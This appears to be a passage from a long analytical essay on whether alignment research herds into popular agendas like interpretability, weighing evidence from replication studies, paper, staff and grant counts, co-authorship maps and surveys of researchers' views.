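If outsiders stay away, the people who test a field's claims will tend to be those who already work together. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, measured how well such claims hold up by comparing 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene with a large set of automated laboratory experiments. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction, so a baseless claim would still pass about half the time.

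To study independence, Danchev and colleagues used 2,493 claims that several papers supported and on which the automated experiments gave a consistent answer. For each pair of papers on a claim, they divided the number of shared authors by the total number of distinct authors across both. The claim's independence score is one minus the average of these overlaps. For example, if two of three papers have identical author lists and the third shares no authors with them, the score is two-thirds. They scored shared methods and shared references the same way, and also measured how far a few authors dominated the papers on each claim, which they called centralisation.

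The odds of replication were 6.3 times as high for claims whose authors were most independent as for claims whose authors were least independent. If a claim in the least independent group had an even chance of replicating, one in the most independent group would have a chance of about 86 percent. Independent methods mattered about as much, and independent references slightly less. The odds for claims from the most centralised communities were about a third of those for claims from the least centralised. A claim with many supporting papers from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

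Close-knit groups also agreed more. Two papers on the same claim reached the same conclusion 98.9 percent of the time if they shared an author and 88.9 percent if they didn't. The extra agreement evidently didn't make the claims more reliable.

The strength of the drug's effect could explain part of these correlations. A strong effect is easy to detect, so many unconnected teams will report it and the automated experiments will also find it. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much the experimental results varied between conditions, but this only partly solves the problem.

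One of their figures supports justified convergence. Among claims that later gained wide support, the first paper's result matched the automated experiments 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for claims that appeared in only one paper. The claims that attracted further work were therefore already better than average when they first appeared. Scientists may have recognised good evidence and followed it, or they may have followed up claims at random and not published their failures, so that only the sounder claims gathered further papers. In either case, a claim's popularity was some evidence of its truth.

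Replication is also a limited measure of scientific success. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* uses a mathematical model of a scientific community to show that a result can be confirmed repeatedly without the community reaching the truth. The same limit applies to replications of interpretability results on today's AI models.

### When separate teams make the same discovery

Two teams that reach the same result without knowing of each other can't have copied each other. *The survival of scientific stylization* (2023) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who developed calculus separately in the late seventeenth century. A coincidence like this can show that people chose a topic because of the evidence, provided the teams were separate, each chose the topic for itself, and no common source led them to it.

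It is hard to establish that two discoveries were made independently. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) examined 80 papers and classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries. Thirty of the 64 came from authors who had spread one finding over several publications. The other 34 counted as independent because their authors mentioned the rival discovery in print, so they knew of it by the time they published. Journals sometimes print such papers back to back, and their authors may cite each other. Dated notebooks, drafts and talks are therefore better evidence of independence than publication dates.

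Herding can produce simultaneous discoveries. If a hundred teams follow a fashion into the same topic, several will probably find the same thing in the same month. They didn't choose the topic independently, even if each found the answer on its own. Judging whether teams chose a topic independently requires knowing when each one took up the problem and what its members then knew about the others.

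Shared precursors weaken the inference even when two teams have never heard of each other. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) cites historians who consider the discoveries of the Bernoulli numbers in Japan and Europe to be independent. The two mathematical cultures were far apart, and the historians argue that the discovery was too specific to be the inevitable result of a general trend. Most modern scientists are much less isolated. They read the same journals and use the same instruments, so a single advance can make the same next step obvious to all of them.

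Even a small chance of a common source makes a large difference. Suppose a team that studies the evidence carefully will choose a topic with probability 0.5 if the topic is promising and 0.1 if it isn't. Two separate teams are then 25 times as likely to choose it if it is promising (0.25 against 0.01). Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that both teams read one influential paper that would have sent them to the topic whatever its merits. The probability that both choose it becomes

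0.1 + (0.9 × 0.25) = 0.325 if the topic is promising, and

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.109 if it isn't.

The coincidence is now only about three times as likely for a promising topic. An outsider should count the influential paper's result only once, as with the fifty readers of one paper. The two teams that brought sparse autoencoders to language models at about the same time may also have read the same earlier work.

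Simultaneous discoveries are also easier to notice than cases where teams saw the same evidence and went in different directions. Nobody keeps a list of those cases, so a collection of simultaneous discoveries can't show how often teams with the same evidence go in the same direction.

### When scientists share an AI tool

A tool can be a common source just as a paper can. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI, from early machine learning to language models. The study represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together, and measured how widely samples of papers were spread. Papers that used AI were spread 4.63 percent less widely than the rest.

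The narrowing doesn't look like imitation. Hao and colleagues found that a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to how much its researchers used AI, whereas the availability of data mattered a lot. Scientists whose tools need large datasets work on topics that have them. They also seem to take little notice of each other's work, since papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less than papers citing a comparable non-AI paper did. Scientists also had career reasons to adopt AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't, although Hao and colleagues could not establish that AI was the cause.

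That study excluded computer science. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) included it in an analysis of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Bekkerman and colleagues measured how much the vocabulary of randomly paired papers overlapped each year and found almost no change in physics or mathematics. Much of the apparent rise in similarity among health and life science papers after 2022 came from standard passages about licensing and authors' contributions, and the trend was much closer to flat once they removed 105 stock phrases.

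Computer science, the discipline closest to alignment, did narrow. The narrowing began well before language models became widely available, continued at a nearly constant rate, and has slowed slightly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to researchers concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. Either herding or a sensible response to methods that worked unusually well could have produced that trend.

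The two studies are compatible. Hao and colleagues compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, and only 0.75 percent of the papers in their sample used AI. Those papers could be noticeably narrower without much effect on science as a whole. Scientists also adopted language models so recently that a change in topics, which takes years to show up in publications, may not be visible yet.

AI agents do not always narrow the methods that scientists use. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent worked on the question 20 times with no memory of earlier attempts. OpenAI's Codex matched the variety of methods in a sample of 20 human teams, and Anthropic's Claude Code exceeded it. But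 both agents departed from the human teams in the same direction when they combined several survey answers into one scale, possibly because they built the scale more uniformly. The researchers chose the question for the agents, so the experiment can't show whether scientists who ask AI what to study would receive similar suggestions.

There is some reason to expect that language models would steer researchers toward the same choices. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews evidence that language models write less varied text than people do, and that people who use them become more alike. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an opinion piece about handing research tasks to AI agents, predicts that the agents will favour well-known methods and highly cited papers. If a hundred newcomers to alignment each privately asked the same model which agenda to join, none would know what the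 others had chosen, and a survey would record a hundred independent decisions. If that prediction is right, the model's advice would also reflect how often people already cite each agenda, so the newcomers would be following other researchers' choices without having looked at them.

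## What paper, headcount and funding counts show about alignment

Several people have counted alignment's papers, staff and grants. Their counts show how crowded each agenda is and how quickly it filled up.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a tracker published in 2026, is one of the most detailed counts. It used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety papers and sorted these into 17 areas. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

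### How concentrated the papers are

| Area | What researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study what a network has learned and how it works | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as people intend | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | Help models withstand inputs designed to fool them | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 286 | 12% |
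| Safeguards | Build filters and other defences around a model | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI on work that people struggle to check | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven other areas | | 267 | 11% |

The four largest of the 17 areas hold 73 percent of the papers. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each share and adding the results, which here gives about 0.16. That is the chance that two papers picked at random come from the same area. Six areas of equal size would give about the same figure.

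The result depends heavily on where the tracker's makers drew the boundaries between research areas. The papers would be as concentrated as five equal areas if red-teaming were merged with adversarial robustness, which overlaps with it a good deal, and as nine if interpretability were split into three equal parts. The measure is therefore better for comparing two groups or periods under the same categories than for judging whether alignment research is too concentrated.

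More than 90 percent of the papers date from 2024 or later, so the totals mostly describe the last three years. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

Some agendas that are active elsewhere hardly appear at these conferences. The tracker lists only nine papers on control, which looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm, and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which includes blog posts, lists 22 pieces of work on control from a single year. Conference reviewers favour work they know how to judge. If researchers on unusual agendas publish elsewhere, the conferences will look more concentrated than the field is.

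Other parts of AI have also become more concentrated. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divides AI research into 150 topics and finds that their shares became more equal until about 2012 and less equal afterwards, possibly because of the rise of deep learning. Bekkerman and colleagues found a similar narrowing in computer science. Alignment researchers use the same models and methods as other AI researchers, so some of their crowding into the same topics may be unrelated to opinions about safety.

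### Growth and concentration

An agenda can grow fast without taking a larger share of the field. As a rough check, the table compares the results of two searches of the preprint server arXiv, one for interpretability terms such as "sparse autoencoders" and "probing", and one for phrases specific to AI safety.

| Year | Interpretability papers | Safety papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20% |
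| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17% |

There were 657 interpretability papers in 2025 (coincidentally also the tracker's total for all years), more than nine times as many as in 2021. Safety papers grew almost elevenfold over the same period. If interpretability had kept its 2021 ratio to safety papers, there would have been about 750 interpretability papers in 2025. Growth in the whole field is therefore enough to explain the entire increase.

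The last year looks different, because interpretability gained 400 papers between 2024 and 2025. At a constant ratio it would have gained about 190, so the other 210 reflect a rise in the ratio. If there was a rush into interpretability, 2025 is the best place to look for it. But the ratio could have risen because of copying, new results or better tools.

The two searches use different terms, so these ratios are not true shares. A paper about probing a language model's grammar may match the first search but not the second. If researchers began describing more of their work as "AI safety" in 2023 and 2024, the ratio would have fallen even if nobody had changed topic.

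Silva counted 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences and found that interpretability's share of them fell from 55.9 percent in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025 as the field grew. The tracker suggests that robustness led in the early years instead. Definitions probably explain much of the difference, because Silva doesn't count robustness work on narrow or already deployed models as safety. Silva's totals imply only about 19 interpretability papers in 2020, compared with about 420 in 2025. With so few papers at the start, one productive laboratory could have shifted the share by several points.

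Narrower searches find far fewer papers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that searching an academic database for "mechanistic interpretability" returned only 23 publications from 2024, while the arXiv search found 257 interpretability papers from that year. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), Khanbayov and Kurban counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at five conferences in 2025.

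Searching by citation causes a different problem by making the field look more connected than it is. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used an AI model to pick out those about safety. Its database now holds nearly 4,000 papers. This method leaves out researchers who worked on the same topic without citing the starting papers. These researchers' agreement would be the best evidence of independent judgement.

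### Counting people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. For each organisation, McAleese looked at its staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what the analysis calls an intuitive guess. One commenter noticed that McAleese's updates had always raised the figures for earlier years and suggested that the current count might be 50 to 100 percent too low.

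Over the same three years, the number of safety papers on arXiv rose ninefold. Researchers may have become more productive, or more of them may have adopted the safety label. Many of the new papers probably also came from university researchers whom McAleese's list of organisations misses.

About 120 of the 600 people work at ten organisations that McAleese classes under interpretability. They include all 40 people counted at Anthropic, although Anthropic also has teams working on control, evaluation and other topics. McAleese classes Google DeepMind's 30 people under "miscellaneous", although it has a well-known interpretability team. Excluding Anthropic lowers interpretability's share from about 20 percent to about 14 percent.

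The classification also doesn't show why each person works on an agenda. A new employee may have joined one of these organisations for its agenda, salary or reputation, and may have had little say over her project. If ten founders or managers chose interpretability and everyone else joined for the salary or reputation, the 120 people represent far fewer than 120 judgements about the agenda.

Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, its term for adjusting a model by optimising its output. That is almost as many as McAleese counts in the whole technical field. Arb includes the teams that refine models at most of the large companies. McAleese tried to include only teams working full time on safety or interpretability, and counts just 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI.

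If those 500 people count as alignment researchers, iterative alignment has many more people than any single line of interpretability work. Yet the review lists only 18 pieces of work for it, or about one for every 28 people. For sparse coding, the branch of interpretability that includes sparse autoencoders, the review lists 44 pieces and estimates that 50 to 100 people work on it, or one piece for every one or two people. The lists are selective, and the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, but the gap is so large that the groups probably do publish at different rates. Counting papers therefore makes interpretability look more popular, relative to other work, than counting people does.

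The larger group, which works on iterative alignment, also has an obvious reason to do so without copying anyone, since companies need that work to make their products useful. Critics of herding in alignment mostly discuss interpretability, perhaps because its researchers publish so much.

The review grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025. Its *Methodology* page puts the field's growth at about 20 percent a year, which would have added only about 60 links. Most of the rest probably came from searching harder, as the reviewers acknowledge in part. They also say that work may count as one agenda because of similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". This is a sensible way to orient newcomers, but it complicates a test for herding. If reviewers group people into an agenda partly because they follow the same leader, finding that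 they share a leader is not evidence of herding.

### Counting money

A list of 79 itemised AI safety grants, worth about $764 million in total, includes only about $1 million for interpretability. Based on that figure, interpretability has about 37 times as many papers per grant dollar as the field's average.

The figure is misleading because it leaves out most interpretability funding. Company salaries are the largest omission. If half of the 40 people McAleese counts at Anthropic worked on interpretability and each cost $300,000 a year, the company would spend $6 million a year on them, six times the listed grants. Investors have also put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability company, in a single round. That round alone would more than close the apparent gap, although investors, unlike donors, expect a return.

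Some of the grants in other categories probably paid for interpretability work. About $326 million went to field-building, such as fellowships and new institutes, and another $84 million had no specific topic. If a student on a general safety fellowship spends three months training sparse autoencoders, the interpretability total does not include that funding.

The $1 million is therefore weak evidence against the idea that donors made interpretability popular. It suggests that few donors gave large grants with interpretability as the stated purpose. But a researcher can choose the topic because she hopes for a company job, or because she thinks a general funder will like it. The tracker also found 120 papers that credited Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in their acknowledgements, and ten that credited the next most common philanthropic funder. A funder with that much reach could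 influence many researchers' choice of topic even if it never told anyone what to study.

### Who works with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They describe AI ethics as concentrating on present harms such as discrimination, and safety as concentrating on the behaviour of increasingly capable systems. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of co-authorship links were within safety or within ethics. The share was lower when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels or rewired the network at random.

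The few connections between the two groups also depended on a small number of people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of links between members of the same group rose to 89.7 percent.

This separation could make herding easier, since people who rarely work with outsiders hear fewer objections to their assumptions. It would also arise if researchers first decided which problem mattered and then looked for colleagues who agreed. Part of the separation comes from the method, because Roytburg and Miller labelled each author by the keywords in that author's papers, so two people who wrote all their papers together received the same label. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it also breaks the connection between shared papers and shared labels.

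The study compares safety with ethics, not one alignment agenda with another. A similar map of agendas within safety would be more relevant here, especially if it showed whether newcomers worked with an agenda's established researchers before or after first publishing on it. A student who takes up interpretability after writing a paper with an interpretability researcher may have copied her co-author, but a student who published on the topic first is less likely to have done so.

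### Patterns that fit both explanations

Popular agendas often start slowly, grow quickly and then level off, which produces an S-shaped curve. Copying can cause this. Suppose that *x* is the share of researchers who have joined an agenda, and that the others join at a rate proportional to how many members they meet. Then

dx/dt = bx(1 − x),

where *b* measures how readily people copy. Growth is slow when there are few members to copy and slow again when few people are left to join. The solution is

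x = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the time at which half have joined.

Now suppose that researchers ignore what their colleagues are doing. Evidence for the agenda builds up steadily, and each researcher joins once it meets her own standard. Suppose also that these standards follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve in which a few people are very easy or very hard to convince and most are in between. Then exactly the same formula gives the share who have joined at any time, so curve-fitting can't distinguish the two explanations.

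A burst of papers after a striking result can come from researchers copying one another or from researchers responding separately to the same result. Sudden growth is common throughout AI. Khanbayov and Kurban studied 80,814 conference papers from 2017 to 2025 and found that several major topics stayed marginal for years and then surged within one to three years. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. The quality of the images gave many researchers a good reason to switch at once, whatever their colleagues did. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, grew smoothly over the same period, but smooth growth doesn't show that its researchers judged it independently.

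Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict which topics would surge, using criteria they had fixed on earlier data. Twenty-seven percent of the topics they flagged later surged, twice the base rate of 13.5 percent. A method like this might help an observer spot a crowd early, but it can't show why the crowd formed, and Khanbayov and Kurban don't try to establish causes.

Funding often follows researchers' attention, as it did for evaluations, which test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The list of itemised grants has none for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million by the end of 2025. Funders might have followed the crowd or read the same results as the researchers. They also need people to fund, so money will tend to follow researchers even if every funder judges the agenda independently. For control, grants appeared in 2021, before the number of papers rose sharply.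 Those funders could have started a fashion or recognised a neglected idea. It would be more informative to see what researchers did when funding disappeared for reasons unrelated to the research, as when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

### Comparing topics inside and outside safety organisations

The tracker's public data would allow a better test. The tracker searched the full text of each safety paper for ties to a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. For 2026, it found a tie in 150 of the 954 papers it could retrieve, or 16 percent, compared with five of nine for 2019.

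Most of the recent conference papers have no recorded connection to safety organisations or their funders, so direct employment or funding can't explain most of the growth in safety research. Hendrycks and Hiscott attribute interpretability's popularity to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Direct employment or funding could still explain much of interpretability's growth if the papers with connections are heavily concentrated in that field.

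The tracker's written summary does not compare the topics of papers with ties to those of papers without. Anyone could do so from its public files by calculating each area's share of both groups for each year.

Suppose interpretability makes up 28 percent of papers both among researchers who share an employer or funder with the safety organisations and among those who don't. That would count against the idea that its popularity depends on the organisations' money or social life. If it made up 45 percent in the first group and 25 percent in the second, that would fit the idea better, but it could also be because insiders understand the problem better or have better access to models.

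Timing would help a little. If interpretability's share rose among insiders a year or two before it rose among outsiders, the outsiders may have followed the insiders. But insiders may have learned of good results earlier, and outsiders may have judged those results for themselves once they heard of them. If the share rose in both groups in the same year, it would be more likely that some event had affected both.

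The 2026 data can show only fairly large differences between the two groups, which contain 150 and 804 papers. If the true share were about 28 percent in both, chance alone would usually produce a gap of up to 8 percentage points. Pooling all the years gives about 600 papers with ties and 1,700 without. This reduces the margin to about 4 points but mixes periods when the field looked very different. The real margins are wider because one team may write several of the papers.

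The tracker's makers estimate that they overlooked about 10 percent of ties, which would put about 17 insider papers among the 804. Missing papers could distort the counts more than missing ties. An earlier count, *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found papers through title keywords and company websites. A reader who checked the dataset thought it had missed about half of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability work. If 40 of a company's 100 safety papers were on interpretability and a search missed half of those, the topic's share would appear to be 25 percent instead of 40.

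A comparison using the tracker would also need to compare outsiders separately with company staff, nonprofit researchers and fellows, because insiders' research differs by employer. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared 383 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies with 795 from six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from the universities. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that stresses existential risk. Companies' better access to data and models could also lead the two groups to study different topics without any copying.

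Outsiders may not be independent either. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' papers on generative AI received an average of 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers, so many outsiders have probably read the insiders' work. The most useful outsiders to study would be those who had never written with an insider and whose first paper on a topic cited none of the safety organisations' leading papers. Some of them may have read those papers without citing them, but they are the people in the data most likely to have chosen for themselves.

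The tracker's classification could hide interpretability researchers outside the safety organisations. It has a separate class for reliability and explainable AI, and the language model sorts papers into that class or safety based on their titles and abstracts. If an outsider's paper studies the inside of a network without mentioning safety, it may be put in the separate class and left out of the comparison. Interpretability would then look less popular outside the safety organisations than it is, and the gap could be mistaken for a sign of herding. Repeating the comparison with that class included would show how much the result depends on what researchers call their work.

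## What alignment researchers think and what they believe others think

Counts of papers and staff show which areas alignment researchers work on, but not whether they believe in that work. Surveyors can ask them whether they do, and what they think their colleagues believe. The second question helps to find people who hide their doubts.

Suppose 40 percent of interpretability researchers privately think their agenda is promising, but on average they predict that 80 percent of their colleagues do. This gap would suggest that many of them keep quiet about their doubts, perhaps to protect their reputations or jobs. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately reject a view but go along with it because everyone else seems to hold it.

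A cascade needn't produce such a gap, because the people in it sincerely believe the agenda is good. In the earlier worked example, where private signals are right 70 percent of the time, researchers who choose after two others have joined are 88 percent confident in the agenda if their own signal is favourable and 57 percent confident if it isn't. Answering a survey honestly, they would all say the agenda is probably good, and they would correctly predict that their colleagues say the same.

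| What a survey of later joiners would find | If the agenda is good | If the agenda is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Think it is probably good, all things considered | 100% | 100% |
| Think it is probably good on their own evidence alone | 70% | 30% |
| Average confidence in it | 78% | 66% |

Most surveys ask the question in the first row, where the two columns are identical. Average confidence differs between the columns, but an analyst could use that difference only if they knew how confident the early choices alone should have made everyone. The second row is much more informative, but it requires recording people's independent impressions before they learn what others think.

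### Own views and predicted views in 2024

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) describes a survey by AE Studio, a company that works on what it calls neglected approaches to alignment. AE Studio posted invitations on LessWrong and the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. About 125 alignment researchers took part. They rated statements on a five-point scale, first giving their own views and later predicting how the alignment community as a whole would answer.

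| Topic | Respondents' own views | Their predictions of the community's views |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of different agendas | Evaluations and interpretability first, theoretical work last | The same general order |
| Human-level AI within five years | Most did not expect it | Most would expect it |
| Alignment research and research that makes AI more capable | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Significant progress on alignment before human-level AI | Fairly hopeful | Much less hopeful |

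Respondents also thought that alignment research was not on track to solve the problem in time, and that existing agendas did not cover the plausible approaches well.

Respondents predicted the ranking accurately, which is evidence against widespread hidden doubt. If many researchers had privately preferred theoretical work but believed their colleagues were devoted to interpretability, the predicted order would have differed from the real one. The errors on other topics make this result more convincing, because they show that the survey could detect gaps between actual and predicted views. They also show that respondents weren't simply assuming everyone agreed with them, since their average prediction would then have matched the average view on every topic.

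Only the general order matches, though. Respondents could have overestimated their colleagues' enthusiasm for every agenda by the same amount and still ranked the agendas correctly.

These answers are consistent with almost every other explanation for the crowding. Researchers in a cascade would have given them, and so would researchers who had each weighed the evidence, deferred to the same few experts or picked the work most likely to lead to a job. Respondents' doubts about the field's progress don't help much in telling these explanations apart, because researchers may expect even the best available agenda to fail. The doubts do make it less likely that respondents were like Eyster and Rabin's naive imitators, who grow ever more certain as a crowd grows. But even those imitators could be certain only that interpretability is better than the alternatives, while doubting that it will work.

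AE Studio suspects that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. The survey didn't test this, and AE Studio has an interest in the explanation because it promotes neglected approaches. Some respondents raised a related worry in written comments, describing the community as insular and too strongly influenced by a few leading thinkers.

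One reader, who had abandoned the questionnaire because it was long and tedious, also criticised the sample, guessing that it was mostly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent of respondents had funding for their work and about 75 percent had been doing it for more than a year. Eighteen percent said they led an alignment organisation or helped to lead one. But most respondents were under 30, and only about 40 percent had been in the field for two years or more. A young sample is a reasonable place to look for newcomers who follow the crowd, but it is less informative about the senior people who set the field's direction.

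Recruiting through forums may also have made the predictions look more accurate than they were. Respondents who read LessWrong were in effect predicting the views of other LessWrong readers. They might have done worse at predicting the views of researchers in universities and companies who never visit the site.

### Asking people not to defer

*Big Picture AI Safety* comes closer to measuring independent impressions. It reports on 17 interviews with AI safety specialists, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own model of the world rather than defer to others. When asked which work would most reduce the risk of existential catastrophe, six chose mechanistic interpretability, the most popular answer, and two spoke against it. Four were keen on black-box evaluations, which test how a model behaves without looking inside it, and four on work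 to help governments and others govern AI.

Supporters of interpretability gave different reasons. Evan Hubinger thought it was the only reliable way to rule out deception by an AI, whereas Neel Nanda called it "big if true". Ajeya Cotra preferred black-box evaluations, which she thought might provide up to 85 percent of what is needed, and doubted there was time for the necessary breakthroughs in interpretability. People who were only repeating a consensus would probably sound more alike, so these differences are mild evidence that the specialists had thought about the question themselves. But people can also find their own reasons for a view they first picked up from others.

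The interviewer chose participants partly for their seniority and diversity of opinion. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential group that several participants criticised. Not every topic came up in every interview, so the nine people who neither backed nor opposed interpretability may have had opinions about it.

A more basic problem is that others' opinions had already been influencing participants for years before they were asked not to defer. Four participants thought that many people in the field don't think enough for themselves. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, said "there's probably lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". If he is right, asking people to set aside others' opinions can only partly work, because they can't correct for an influence they never noticed.

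A better approach would be to record people's impressions when they enter the field. A fellowship could ask applicants to rate each agenda before they meet a mentor or hear how popular it is. Six months later, it could ask the fellows to rate each agenda twice, once using only their own reasoning and once also taking account of what others think. The difference between these two ratings would show how much weight the fellows knowingly give to other people's views. A change from their original ratings to their later independent ones would be harder to interpret, since it could come from new evidence or from influence they hadn't noticed.

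Keeping the two numbers separate would also help the group correct itself. Suppose researchers' own reasoning gives an agenda a 40 percent chance of being worthwhile, but they all believe their colleagues put it at 80 percent. If they weight the two figures equally, they will report 60 percent. If each survey's result is published before the next survey, researchers can replace their guess about their colleagues with the published figure. They will then report 50 percent, then 45, and gradually approach 40. This works only if they remember their original 40 percent. If they come to think of 60 percent as their own judgement, they will keep reporting 60.

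### Specialists' priorities and published papers

A mismatch between what specialists recommend and what the field does might also look like evidence of herding. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, a category that includes much of alignment. They invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written important papers in those areas, and 53 responded.

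Respondents rated only the areas they knew, scoring importance and tractability from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a promise score out of 25.

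| Area | Promise | Ratings of importance |
|---|---|---|
| How new abilities emerge as models grow | 21.25 | 3 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 20.22 | 3 |
| Evaluations for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 19.70 | 9 |
| Evaluations of hacking ability | 19.13 | 4 |

Six of the ten highest-ranked areas involved better evaluations of dangerous abilities. Respondents thought understanding the mechanisms behind a model's reasoning was important, but didn't think $10 million would achieve much there in two years. Yet interpretability is the largest area in the count of conference safety papers described earlier, making up 28 percent of the papers.

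The exact order shouldn't carry much weight. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its score would have fallen to 19.83 and its rank from first to third. Different people also rated each area, and many of them worked in the area they rated. A high score may therefore mean that an area has enthusiastic specialists, not that the whole field prefers it.

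Even without herding, a perfectly measured ranking could differ from the distribution of papers. The tractability question concerned extra money, which achieves less where many people already work. Suppose an agenda's total value rises with the square root of the number of people on it, and interpretability is worth twice as much as evaluations when both have the same number of people. The best split of 100 researchers is then 80 on interpretability and 20 on evaluations. At that point, one more researcher would add the same value to either, so specialists should rate further investment in the two equally, even though interpretability has four times as many people.

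The two-year limit also disadvantages slow research, and an evaluation that a company runs on its own model may never become a conference paper. If the specialists are right that evaluations deserve more of any additional funding, some researchers should probably switch. But they might be working on interpretability because it suits their skills or is easier to publish, not because they copied anyone.

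### Watching opinions change between rounds

A single survey can't show whether people influenced one another, but several rounds might. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study covered 24 risks from AI, not research agendas. It began with 272 experts in September 2025 and held further rounds in October and November.

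This design allows a simple measure of influence. Let *x₁* be an expert's first answer, *m* the group average that she then sees, and *x₂* her second answer. The share of the distance that she moves towards the group is

w = (x₂ − x₁) / (m − x₁).

If she first gives a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, sees an average of 21 percent and changes her answer to 9 percent, *w* is 4/16, or 0.25. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the group, and a value of 1 would mean she adopted its average. An analyst could estimate the typical *w* for a whole panel from everyone's changes.

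Some of this movement would happen without any influence. An expert who carelessly answers 40 percent when the average is 20 might say 35 percent if asked again the next day, which would give a *w* of 0.25 even if she never saw the group's answers. A randomly chosen comparison group should therefore answer twice without feedback. Saeri and colleagues' questionnaire may have had the opposite problem of hiding some influence, because it filled in each expert's previous answers in later rounds. This saves time but makes leaving an answer unchanged the easiest option.

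Dropouts can also make a panel seem to agree more than it did before. If eight experts answer 20 percent and two answer 60 percent, the average is 28 percent. If those two then drop out, the average falls to 20 percent and the panel looks unanimous, although nobody has changed their mind. In Saeri and colleagues' study, 58 of the 272 experts did not finish all three rounds, so a fair comparison would include only the 214 who did.

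Saeri and colleagues report the experts' ratings but not how much those ratings changed between rounds. Their data are online, so others could calculate the changes if the files include each round's answers. The changes matter for interpreting points of agreement, such as the heavy responsibility of companies that develop general-purpose AI. Agreement that existed in September would be much stronger evidence than agreement that first appeared in November, after two rounds of feedback.

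Even with those figures, it would be hard to tell imitation from learning. The experts saw charts of the group's ratings together with written reasons, so someone who moved towards the average might have been persuaded by an argument. They also saw AI-generated summaries of the comments, and a mistake in a summary could have misled many of them at once. At least some experts resisted the group in their comments. One complained that others ignored how often users deliberately prompt AI systems to produce toxic content.

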